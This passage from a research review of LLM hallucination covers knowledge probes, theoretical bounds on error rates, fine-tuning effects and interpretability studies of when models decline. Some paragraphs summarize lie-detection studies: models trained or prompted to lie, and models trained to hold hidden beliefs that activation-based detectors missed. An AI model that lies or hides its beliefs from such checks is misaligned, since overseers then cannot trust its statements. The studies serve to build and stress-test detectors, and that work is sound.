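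Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, turned this idea into a definition. For a given question, they paired every right candidate answer with every wrong one. A model's knowledge of the fact, K, is the share of pairs in which the right answer gets the higher score. The score can be external, using only the model's token probabilities, or internal, such as the output of a probe. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal score gives a clearly higher K than every external one.

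They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion weights on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. One question was which company makes the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. The model Gemma 2 scored the candidates as follows:

| Candidate answer | Probability of producing it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | almost 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
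| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | almost 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | almost 0 | almost 0 | 0.002 |
| K | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Gemma would answer "BMW" about three times in four, but the probe ranked both right answers above all the wrong ones. Averaged over all models and questions, the probe's K was 40% higher than that of the best external score. The difference was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama, mainly because P(True) worked well on Llama.

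On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. The researchers then added the right answer to the candidates by hand, and on 9% of all questions the probe ranked it above every wrong answer. In those cases the models had the fact, but repeated sampling would not have revealed it.

This knowledge is difficult to use. Choosing the answer the probe scored highest among 1,000 samples raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the right answer had always been among the candidates, but adding it requires already knowing it. Deciding whether to abstain also requires comparing answers to different questions, not just ranking candidates for one question. The probe gave "Volvo Buses" a score of only 0.465, so a system that accepted answers scoring above 0.5 would have rejected it. Gekhman and colleagues also trained and tested the probe on questions about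 the same four relations, so their results don't show whether it would work on other subjects.

### Probes on new kinds of question

Researchers have disputed since 2023 whether probes work on unfamiliar questions. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) examined two early methods. Azaria and Mitchell had trained a probe on statements labelled true or false. Burns and colleagues used no labels, and instead searched the hidden states for a feature that, like truth, takes opposite values for a statement and its negation. In *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, a shorter account on the forum LessWrong, Levinstein and Herrmann report that both methods failed to generalize in very basic ways on Meta's LLaMA 30B.

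The main difficulty was negation. A probe that recognized "Paris is the capital of France" as true could fail on "Paris is not the capital of Spain". *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) notes that this happened even when the training data included negated statements. The method without labels has a further problem. A probe can meet its condition by detecting whether the word "not" is present, because that flips between a statement and its negation just as truth does.

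*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) questions the conclusion. It proposes that how well a probe generalizes depends more on the language model than on the probe, so probes might generalize better on more capable models. However, it sets a low bar for successful generalization, counting any AUROC above 0.5, which is chance level.

Results on questions and answers are also mixed. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the other nine. Most did better than chance, but they rarely beat the model's token scores, which need no training. When they did, the training and test datasets mostly required similar skills, such as two collections of factual questions. The researchers infer that models have several separate signals of truth, each tied to a skill. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) tried Azaria and Mitchell's method on sentences that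 a language model had generated, and found its accuracy too low for practical use even when a model had also generated the training sentences.

A probe can also score well for the wrong reasons. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied detectors on RAGTruth, a collection of responses based on supplied text. One leading detector had an AUROC of 0.73 on the whole collection but only 0.40 to 0.64 on each of its three tasks. The overall score was higher because one task, turning structured data into prose, produced far more errors than the others. A rule that flagged every response to that task, regardless of content, scored 0.71. Detectors trained on RAGTruth had overall AUROCs of only 0.48 to 0.55 when tested on another dataset.

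Most of these errors are mistakes about a supplied document, so the figures don't carry over directly to questions answered from memory. But the same problem could occur with those questions if, for example, a model made most of its errors on questions about music and the probe learned to recognize music rather than errors. Dubanowska and colleagues recommend testing every detector on a dataset it wasn't trained on, and detecting narrower things, such as whether a model recognizes the person or thing in question.

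### Detection results in 2026

The highest recent scores come from *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026), which reports AUROCs of 0.904 to 1.000 for linear probes on three models with 7 to 8 billion weights. The test items were new to the probes but came from the same four benchmarks as the training items, so a probe could succeed by learning how a benchmark's false items differ from its true ones in style or topic. Methods based on repeated sampling scored no higher than 0.541 in the same tests, far below the 0.790 that Farquhar and colleagues measured for semantic entropy, so the set-up seems to have suited probes much better than sampling.

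*Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (Mrykhin and Malykh, 2026) adds a few trainable vectors to the model's input to help bring out the signal before a probe reads it. The method outperformed ordinary linear probes on trivia, mathematics and medical questions when the training and test questions came from the same set. Transfer to very different sets remained difficult.

*Grounding Probes* (2026) reports that a probe can detect one model's hallucinations from the hidden states of another model. This could help outsiders check closed models, whose hidden states they can't read. The second model has no access to the first one's uncertainty, so the probe must be using something else, such as what the second model knows about the subject. A probe on a model's own hidden states may likewise be detecting signs of a doubtful claim that any model's states would contain, rather than self-knowledge. Kadavath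 and colleagues' experiment with two models also suggested this. *Grounding Probes* doesn't include a probe on the first model's own states, so it can't show how much information is lost by using the second model's states instead.

Research on detecting lies faces the same problem of generalization. A lie should be easier to detect than an honest error, because a model that lies has the right answer available. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic reports an average AUROC of 0.82 from asking models, including models it had trained to lie, whether their own statements were truthful. The best technique, which also used prompting but with a model given extra honesty training, reached 0.88. However, the models trained to lie were not trained to defend their lies in other contexts, such as when asked to judge them, which may have made those lies easier to detect by asking.

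Probes for lies can fail when the model plays a role. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) collected 8,916 responses from three models answering as characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the eight probes tested couldn't reliably separate true answers from false ones given in character. A probe may follow what the character believes instead of what is true.

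### Is the signal hidden or absent?

Some researchers conclude that models contain a signal of truth and that better methods could extract it. Orgad and colleagues suggest that a model may have the right answer but produce one that sounds more likely, because training rewards it for predicting likely text. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) blame existing probes, arguing that they rest on three flawed assumptions, and propose a method that sorts statements into more than two classes.

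Yona and colleagues take the opposite view, that the information needed to tell right answers from wrong ones is "often absent even from the model's latent states" (its hidden states). Their evidence is that probes generalize poorly and that models make confident errors. This view supports their conjecture that models can't tell right from wrong answers well enough to remove hallucinations without also withholding many right answers.

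Neither piece of evidence settles whether a model's hidden states contain a usable sign of its errors. A probe that fails on new questions may have learned quirks of its training set and missed a signal that is present. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* shows that a model's certainty can be misleading. However, the errors it covers are on facts that the model could state correctly when asked plainly, and Simhi and colleagues tested measures of certainty, not probes.

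The information a probe needs is more likely to be missing from a model's internal states when the model has learned something false or never learned the fact. If it has learned a falsehood, it may process it just as it processes a true fact, leaving a probe nothing to detect. If it never learned the fact, no probe can find the right answer, though one may still detect from the hidden states that the model is guessing. Orgad and colleagues' results are consistent with this, with high AUROCs for questions that drew many different answers and low ones for repeated errors.

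Most of these experiments used models with fewer than 10 billion weights, and the signal may be clearer in larger models. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested four lie detectors on 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion weights, using prompts that led the models to lie. All four detectors worked better on more capable models. But every detector that used activations or token probabilities did much worse on 13 models specially trained to hold hidden beliefs. Only a detector that read the models' written reasoning still worked well, partly because Cooney had used that reasoning to verify what the models believed.

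## The statistical argument that training on text produces false statements, 2023 to 2025

Researchers use repeated sampling and probes to detect errors in a trained model. Separate theoretical work tries to explain why training produces errors and to predict how many to expect. It starts with facts such as birthdays. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

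A birthday is an arbitrary fact. No rule connects people with their dates of birth, so a model can reliably give someone's birthday only if the training text stated it and the model retained it. Other facts are systematic, and a model that has learned the rules behind them can state them correctly without having seen them. For example, perhaps nobody had ever written down that 17 is less than 124,398, but a model that has learned how numbers work can still produce that statement.

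### Calibration in a text generator

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, worked out the argument for an idealized world where every training document is true and states at most one arbitrary fact, the documents are independent samples from one unchanging source, and the model writes without a prompt. Their example of an arbitrary fact is what a woman called Alexa Wilkins ate for lunch last Tuesday, where she ate it and why she chose it. If a model makes errors even in this world, bad data and confusing questions can't be the only causes.

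Kalai and Vempala's argument uses a kind of calibration that compares the probability that a model produces a statement with how often that statement occurs in ordinary text. The usual kind requires a confidence score for each answer. In Kalai and Vempala's sense, a model is calibrated if the statements it produces with a probability of one in a million have an average frequency of one in a million in ordinary text, and the same holds at every other probability. Some of these statements can be false and never occur in the text, as long as others occur often enough to keep the average at one in a million.

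### Estimating what the training text left out

A calibrated model has to give some probability to facts that the training text happened to omit. To estimate how much, Kalai and Vempala use a method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. It estimates the chance that the next observation will be new from the share of observations that occur exactly once.

Suppose a body of text contains 100 million statements of birthdays, and 20 million of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. If someone removes one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that the remaining text lacks that birthday. A new statement from the same source is almost equivalent to the removed one, so it also has about a 20% chance of giving a birthday that the text lacks.

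About 20% of a calibrated model's birthday statements should therefore be about birthdays it has never seen. The model can't tell which of these are true because birthdays follow no pattern, and there are 364 false birthdays for each true one, so nearly all of these statements will be false.

Kalai and Vempala's bound makes this precise. For 99% of possible training sets of *n* documents,

Hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts ÷ possible false ones) − 7 ÷ √*n*

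The last term allows for chance variation in the sample and is tiny for large training sets. The third is negligible when false statements vastly outnumber true ones, as they do for lunches. If half of all statements about lunches appear only once, a calibrated model should get about half of its own statements about lunches wrong. For birthdays, the third term is 300/364, or 82%, which makes this version of the bound useless, a problem the 2025 paper fixes.

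The bound also assumes that all unseen statements are about equally likely to be true. For example, the bound is weaker if some people eat the same lunch every day, because a model can learn their habits.

No general argument could prove a hallucination rate much higher than the share of facts seen once, because Kalai and Vempala describe a simple program that doesn't exceed that share and is almost perfectly calibrated. The program memorizes every fact in its training data and invents new ones at the estimated rate.

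The theory does not explain some familiar hallucinations, such as invented references to books and articles. The title of a real article usually appears in many places, such as the author's website, indexes and other papers' references, so few titles should appear only once. Kalai and Vempala suggest that invented references have other causes, such as the limited capacity of models, and that changes to pretraining might fix them.

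### From writing statements to judging them

Kalai and colleagues extended the argument to questions and answers, including the answer "I don't know", and connected it to classification, a well-understood problem in machine learning. They imagine a test called Is-It-Valid, in which a program must classify statements as valid or erroneous. Half of the statements are valid and drawn in proportion to how often they occur in text, and the other half are picked at random from a set of plausible false statements.

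Any language model can take this test. If there are |E| possible errors, the program accepts a statement as valid when the model's probability of producing it is above 1/|E|. The paper proves that

error rate of the generator ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V| ÷ |E| − δ

|V| is the number of valid statements. δ measures miscalibration at this one threshold. It is the difference between the share of the model's output that consists of accepted statements and the share of ordinary text that consists of them.

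The inequality follows from the two ways of failing the test. If the program accepts a false statement, the model produces that statement with a probability above 1/|E|, which is at least twice the statement's weight in the test. If the program rejects true statements that make up 20% of ordinary text, at least 20% of a calibrated model's output must consist of statements below the threshold. There are only |V| true statements, and each one below the threshold has a probability of at most 1/|E|. Together they account for at most |V|/|E|, a very small share, so the rest of the output below the threshold must be false.

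For example, suppose that 20% of the birthdays people ask about were missing from the training text. The model knows all the others, and for each missing one it spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the program rejects all 365 dates. It is wrong about 20% of the valid half of the test, or 10% of the whole test. Doubling this gives 20%. With questions, the second term becomes the number of valid responses per question divided by the number of errors. Here it is 2/364, because the right date and "I don't know" are both valid, and δ is zero. The model must therefore get at least 19.5% of the questions wrong. Its actual error rate is 364/365 of 20%, or 19.9%.

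Pretraining tends to make δ small. It penalizes a model for giving low probability to the text that came next. If δ were not zero, scaling the probabilities of all accepted statements up or down would reduce this penalty, and training would normally find such an easy improvement. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on a multiple-choice test after pretraining and less so after post-training, although this is a simpler kind of calibration.

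### What a 20% singleton rate predicts

In practice nobody knows which birthdays are missing, so Kalai and colleagues estimate their share from the singleton rate. This is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples, *N*. For arbitrary facts with a single way of writing each answer, the bound is, again with 99% probability,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2 ÷ |E| − (35 + 6 ln *N*) ÷ √*N* − δ

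where |E| is now the number of wrong answers per question. With a singleton rate of 20% and 100 million examples, the error rate is at least 20 − 0.5 − 1.5 = 18.0%, minus any miscalibration. With one million examples the guarantee drops to 7.7%, because the third term grows to 11.8%. The paper's rule of thumb, that a 20% singleton rate means at least 20% errors, is therefore a good approximation only for large amounts of data.

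The 20% is a share of mentions, not of people. If a text gives Einstein's birthday 91 times and nine other people's birthdays once each, nine of the ten people appear once, but the singleton rate is 9%. The predicted error rate assumes that questions about each person's birthday come up as often as that birthday does in the text. A test that asks mainly about obscure people would produce many more errors.

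Under the theorem, a model could remember every fact it saw once, and its errors would then be about people who never appeared in the training text. The facts that appear once are used only to estimate how many such people there are. Real models forget some of what they read, and real training text contains mistakes, so one would expect more errors than the bound requires.

The inequality also covers errors not caused by missing facts. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials. The question contains all the information needed, but the model processes tokens such as "EEP" and "SEE" rather than individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that spells the word out first, counts letters reliably. Kalai and colleagues classify V3's mistake as a poor-model error. A better model can avoid such errors, but no model can work out an arbitrary fact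 that its training text omitted.

### Rare facts and false ones

Real models struggle to learn facts that are merely rare. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) counts, for each question in several trivia sets, the pretraining documents that mention both the subject of the question and its answer. It reports that accuracy rises with this count in models with up to 176 billion weights, and that the relationship is causal. Larger models learned rare facts better, but it estimates that the models of 2022 would have needed to be many orders of magnitude larger to do well on questions with few such documents. Giving the models relevant documents to read made them less dependent on their training data.

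Training on more text doesn't necessarily solve this. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes web text as following a steep power law, in which a few facts occur very often and most occur rarely. Kalai and Vempala point out that in this kind of data, the share of items that appear exactly once often stays constant as the collection grows. A larger web crawl repeats some facts that had appeared only once, but it also adds facts that hadn't appeared before.

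False statements in the training text cause further errors. The theorems assume that the text contains none, so these errors add to the ones they predict. A model that has read a false statement many times may repeat it consistently, and methods that check whether repeated answers agree would then miss the error. Kalai and colleagues note that post-training reduces some errors of this kind, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

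### Fine-tuning on facts that are new to the model

Developers can also cause hallucinations after pretraining, when they fine-tune a model on example questions and answers, often written by people. If an answer contains a fact the model hasn't learned, the example trains it to assert something it has no basis for.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized model from Google, before any post-training. They took questions on 12 kinds of fact, such as where a place is, and first established which answers the model already knew. They put each question to it with ten different prompts, and for each prompt they recorded the model's most likely answer and 16 sampled ones. This gave 170 answers per question, from which they defined four categories:

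- Highly known: the most likely answer was right with all ten prompts (24% of questions).
- Maybe known: it was right with some of the prompts (23%).
- Weakly known: it was never right, but at least one sampled answer was (17%).
- Unknown: none of the 170 answers was right (36%).

They then fine-tuned copies of the model on equal-sized sets of examples from different categories, and tested each copy on other questions. Because the model answered every test question, any drop in accuracy meant more false answers. The table compares stopping at the best point, after 5 to 10 passes through the examples, with training for 50 passes, by which time the model had learned all of them.

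| Facts used for fine-tuning | All test questions: stopped early | All test questions: 50 passes | Highly known test questions: stopped early | Highly known test questions: 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |
| Natural mixture | 43.5% | 41.8% | 98.0% | 95.5% |

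After 50 passes through unknown facts, the model got nearly half of the highly known questions wrong, although it had answered them reliably before. The damage came late because the model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. At the early stopping point, the model had learned only a few unknown facts, and removing the unknown examples from mixed sets made almost no difference to accuracy.

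Gekhman and colleagues also fitted a straight-line formula to the accuracies after every pass:

Accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned ÷ all examples) − 8.3 × (unknown examples learned ÷ all examples)

So learning an unknown fact lowered accuracy about as much as learning a known one raised it. The formula explained 86% of the variation in accuracy. On seven other kinds of fact absent from the fine-tuning data, the effects were smaller (+3.2 and −3.0) but had the same signs. Fine-tuning a model on the locations of unfamiliar towns can thus make it worse at naming the founders of companies.

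This transfer suggests, as Gekhman and colleagues argue, that the model learns to answer without a basis. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) summarizes research that points to another mechanism, in which newly learned answers become more probable even in irrelevant contexts. Both explanations could be true. One result supports the first: replacing the unknown answers with "I don't know" prevented the later drop in accuracy. When half the training set was unknown to the model, accuracy had fallen from 43.0% at the earlier stopping point to 38.8% at the later one. With the replacement, accuracy on the questions the model chose to answer was 61.8% at both points, though it answered fewer than 60% of all questions and gave fewer right answers overall.

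The experiment used one model and short questions, and it trained the model for 50 passes, when a careful developer would stop much earlier. It shows that fine-tuning on new facts can cause hallucinations, but not how many hallucinations in commercial chatbots have this cause.

### Claims that hallucination is inevitable

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) make a stronger claim in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, that any model used as a general problem solver will hallucinate. They define hallucination as any disagreement between a model and a function that gives the correct output for every input. They infer their claim from a proof that no model can learn all computable functions.

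The proof uses diagonalization. Every possible language model is a computer program, so one can arrange the models in a numbered list. One then defines the correct answer to question 1 to differ from the first model's answer, the correct answer to question 2 to differ from the second model's answer, and so on, so every model on the list gets at least one question wrong. Assigning infinitely many questions to each model, instead of one, makes every model wrong infinitely often.

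*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes from this theorem that models can't eliminate their own hallucinations by internal means such as step-by-step reasoning and will always need external aids. If so, self-knowledge alone could never fully prevent hallucination.

However, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* that a model can be wrong on infinitely many questions and still be wrong very rarely. Suppose users ask question 1 half of the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on without end. A model that is wrong on every question from number 21 onwards is wrong on infinitely many questions, but users will encounter an error only about once in a million questions.

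Suzuki and colleagues prove that, with enough correct training data, some training method can make the probability of error as small as one likes, whatever the truth is. Their method memorizes every question and answer it sees and returns an empty string for any other question. For questions of up to 20 characters in a 27-character alphabet, their formula requires more than 10³⁰ examples. They use the method only to show that diagonalization can't explain the hallucinations people encounter in practice, which must come from the data or the training method.

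This reply doesn't conflict with the singleton bound, because the two results consider different amounts of data. With unlimited text from an unchanging world, the share of unseen facts shrinks towards zero, and the errors can shrink with it. The singleton rate estimates that share for the text a developer has. Kalai and Vempala's theorem assumes perfectly representative training data, although Suzuki and colleagues set it aside as concerning data that differs from the real world.

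### The trade-off between errors and breadth

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, study a model that sees examples of true statements and must generate new ones. The model has breadth if it can eventually produce every true statement it hasn't seen. They prove that for most interesting collections of possible truths, no model that writes one token at a time can have breadth without also producing false statements.

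A toy case shows why. All possible statements are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and either all of them are true or exactly one is false. However many true statements a model has seen, one it hasn't seen may be false or may not have come up yet. The model must be able to produce that statement to achieve breadth, but it can't do so without risking an error. A model that only produces statements numbered higher than any it has seen will eventually stop making errors, because it will have seen a number higher than that of any false statement. But it will never produce the true statements it skipped.

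The conflict disappears if the model also sees examples labelled as false, since one such label is enough to show which statement to avoid. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that with negative examples, a model can achieve both aims for any countable collection of possible truths. They suggest this means feedback in post-training may be crucial. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) extends the theory to models that may make errors at a limited rate. For every rate, there is a collection of possible truths for which a model can achieve that rate but no lower one. Like the earlier results, this one doesn't account for how much computation is needed.

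### Models that can decline

None of these theorems rules out a useful model that doesn't hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues describe one that consists of a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and replies "I don't know" to everything else, so it can answer only a narrow range of questions. The diagonal argument doesn't apply to this model because it only works if "I don't know" counts as a wrong answer.

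A model that declines to answer when it doesn't know escapes the singleton bound because declining increases δ. Suppose again that 20% of the birthdays people ask about are missing from the training text, and that the text always states a date. A model that gives the known birthdays and declines the rest makes no errors. The responses it gives with high probability make up all of its output but only 80% of ordinary text, which never says "I don't know". The difference, δ, is 20%, which lowers the bound to zero or below. A pretrained model doesn't behave like this because it imitates text, and people who write about someone's birthday usually know the date.

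The title *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* is easy to misread, because "calibrated" here refers to how a model imitates text. A model that declines to answer is miscalibrated in that sense, but its confidence can be perfectly calibrated in the ordinary sense if it is sure of the answers it does give and all of them are right. Kalai and Vempala warn against concluding that hallucination is inevitable. They also see no conflict with the evidence that models can recognize their own errors, because even an ideal model would produce false statements if its goal were to predict text.

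The theorems thus give a reason to expect base models, meaning models straight after pretraining, to make errors at a rate that depends on how many facts the text left out. They don't establish how many of those errors post-training can remove from deployed models. Kalai and colleagues attribute the remaining errors largely to tests that reward guessing. But removing them also requires a model to distinguish the birthdays it has learned from those it hasn't. A program that memorizes its training data can do this by checking its list, but a language model has only its weights, which encode some facts strongly, some weakly and some not at all.

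## How a model decides between answering and declining, 2024 to 2026

Since 2024, researchers have found signals inside language models that track whether a name is familiar and influence whether the model answers or declines. These signals serve a similar purpose to checking a list of memorized facts, which a model doesn't have.

### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

To isolate such signals, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild each of the model's hidden states as a sum of a few patterns from a very large dictionary. Many of these patterns, called features, are active only in text about one recognizable thing. Researchers can strengthen or remove a feature while the model runs to see how the model's output changes.

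Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, studied Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion weights, and repeated the work on Llama 3.1 8B. They asked each model for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they dropped the cases in between. They then looked for features that, in all four categories, were active on known names but not on unknown ones, or the reverse.

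"Do I Know This Entity?" reports some features that respond to names the model recognizes and others that respond to names it doesn't, mostly in the middle layers. In the smaller Gemma model, one feature responded to "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", and another to "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine".

To test whether these features affect declining, the researchers asked the chat version of the model 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the smaller Gemma decline almost every time, and removing it from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it could still make the model answer a question it would otherwise decline. For example, the model normally declined to answer about a made-up player called Wilson Brown, but it invented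 an answer when this feature was strengthened. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma and in Llama.

The added patterns were about twice as large as the hidden states they were added to, so these experiments show what the features can do under extreme conditions. The removal experiment is better evidence that the model relies on the unknown-name feature in ordinary use. The features came from the base model, before any chat training, so Ferrando and colleagues think that fine-tuning taught the model to decline in response to a signal that pretraining had already produced.

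The same signal affects recall. In later layers, components called attention heads copy facts from the name's position to the position where the answer begins. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made these heads draw less on the name, even for names familiar to the model.

The signal could make the model decline almost every question, but it had much less effect on the model's answers about its own knowledge. When asked "Are you sure you know" a given film or player, the smaller Gemma leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names, and changing the features shifted its answer only a little.

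Ferrando and colleagues also looked for features that predict errors when a model does answer. The best one in an earlier 2-billion-weight Gemma chat model was active on text about missing information, such as a news report that the cause of a fire was still under investigation. Its activation just before the answer began separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73, near the low end of the range for other confidence scores.

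### A default tendency to decline

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how such features interact in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They built a more readable stand-in by replacing part of the model with 30 million features, then mapped which features strengthen or weaken others on a given prompt. Because the stand-in is imperfect, they tested these maps by changing features in Haiku itself.

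Their main example is Michael Batkin, a name that Haiku doesn't recognize. Given the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", Haiku continues with "Pickleball", as one would expect from a predictor of text. If a user asks in a chat which sport Batkin plays, Haiku apologizes and responds that it can't find a record of such a sports figure. Lindsey and colleagues explain the difference as follows:

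1. The chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features. This seems to happen for any question from a user, so the default is to decline.
2. The name activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" features. These also seem to be on by default, for any name.
3. Features related to sports push Haiku towards naming a sport. With Batkin, the "can't answer" features outweigh them, and the apology begins.
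4. If the question is about Michael Jordan, features specific to Jordan activate "known answer" and "known entity" features. These suppress the "can't answer" features, and Haiku answers "Basketball".

The interventions mostly supported this account. Strengthening the "known answer" features in the Batkin question made Haiku name a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Weakening them in the Jordan question sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". But strengthening the "unknown name" features did not make Haiku decline the Jordan question. The researchers also generally had to push features well beyond their normal activity to get a clear effect. They conclude they have found only part of the mechanism.

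The method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts the team tried, and the published examples come from that quarter. Even for those prompts, the maps cover a small fraction of what the model computes. They also don't explain why the attention heads draw on particular earlier words, so they can't show the effect on recall that Ferrando and colleagues found in Gemma.

Both studies found familiarity features that influence whether a model declines, so this finding is fairly solid for models from three developers. The evidence that models decline by default is weaker, because it comes from tracing a few prompts in one model, and Ferrando and colleagues did not test for it.

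### When the name is familiar but the fact is not

Lindsey and colleagues also traced a hallucination that occurred without any intervention. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep-learning researcher, Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. When asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher who co-wrote the study, it declined.

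With Batson, none of the "known answer" features were active, and when the researchers switched them on, Haiku hallucinated. With Karpathy, several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features were already active, though more weakly than with Jordan. When the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the "can't answer" features recovered and Haiku declined.

The "known answer" features responded to Karpathy's name even though Haiku could not correctly name a paper of his, so their label overstates what they detect. Lindsey and colleagues leave open whether the mechanism reflects any deeper awareness of what the model knows or is only a plausible guess based on the names in the question.

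A single traced example can't show how many hallucinations arise this way. But if the mechanism is common, models should be better at declining questions about obscure people than questions about obscure facts about famous people. The question about the energy content of coal coke contains no unfamiliar name, so a check on names would not lead the model to decline it. DeepSeek-V3's three wrong birthdays for Kalai, a published researcher, could be errors of this kind, though Kalai and colleagues did not trace their cause. Ferrando and colleagues' experiment was unlikely to reveal the problem, because it compared names for which the model got several facts right with names for which it got every fact wrong.

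*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) points out that Haiku appears to check whether a name is familiar separately from retrieving facts about it. This fits the Gemma results, where the familiarity signal influenced retrieval. To catch the Karpathy error, a model would need information to flow the other way, so that a failed or weak retrieval makes it decline.

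### Predicting one's own answers

A model that could examine its own retrieval would have a better basis for declining than whether a name is familiar. To test for this ability, researchers have looked for information about a model that the model can use but an outside observer can't. Asking the model about itself can't establish the ability, because training text is full of people describing their doubts and a model can produce similar descriptions whatever is happening inside it.

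In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict properties of their own answers. For example, a model had to predict the second character of its answer to a prompt without writing the answer first. Before training on this task, models did little better than always guessing the most common result. Training GPT-4o on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour raised its accuracy on new sets of prompts from 32.6% to 49.4%.

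The researchers then trained models on each other's behaviour. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, generally the stronger model, predicted Llama's with only 31.8% accuracy. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour with 49.4% accuracy, compared with 36.6% when Llama predicted it. More training examples didn't close the gap.

In another test, researchers trained GPT-4o on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which changed how GPT-4o answered other prompts. This extra training included no questions about GPT-4o itself. On the prompts where its answers had changed, its predictions of its own answers matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%.

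Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may internally begin to compute its answer, then use that computation to predict the property it was asked about. This would explain why the models failed to predict properties of long answers, such as whether a film review they wrote would be positive, because a model can't work out a whole review before producing its first token.

This kind of self-prediction could help a model recognize when its answers are unstable. If a model asked to name an animal would say "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, it should predict a 70% chance that the second letter of its answer is "a". On a task like this, training Llama on its own behaviour reduced the average error in these probabilities from 23.0 to 8.7 points, whereas training it on another model's behaviour reduced the error only to 21.3. The training examples contained only the most likely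 answers, so the information about how often the alternatives occur must have come from elsewhere. Llama improved less on other properties.

But a model can predict its answer without knowing whether the answer is true. Even if Haiku had correctly predicted that it would name the ImageNet paper, it would not have learned that Karpathy wasn't an author. The models in *Looking Inward* were also no better than other models at predicting whether hints or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would sway them. Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5% accuracy. Training models to predict their own behavior did not consistently improve their performance on most other tests of self-knowledge.

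Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, question whether a model's advantage in predicting its own behavior shows introspection. Models with similar training behave similarly and should predict each other well, and every model is most similar to itself, so it could have this advantage without introspecting. A fair test has to compare how well a model predicts itself with how well a near-copy predicts it.

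Song and colleagues ran such a test on 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion weights, without extra training. For pairs of sentences such as "The keys are here" and "The keys is here", they measured which sentence a model gave a higher probability, and separately asked it which was better English. If a model can consult its own knowledge of grammar, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match the probabilities of a near-copy, such as a model that differs only in the random numbers used to start training. The researchers found no such advantage for grammar or for predicting words.

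The models usually picked the right sentence by both methods, but the two sets of choices agreed only weakly. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was about 0.25. This suggests that a model's answers about grammar draw on different knowledge from the probabilities it uses to write.

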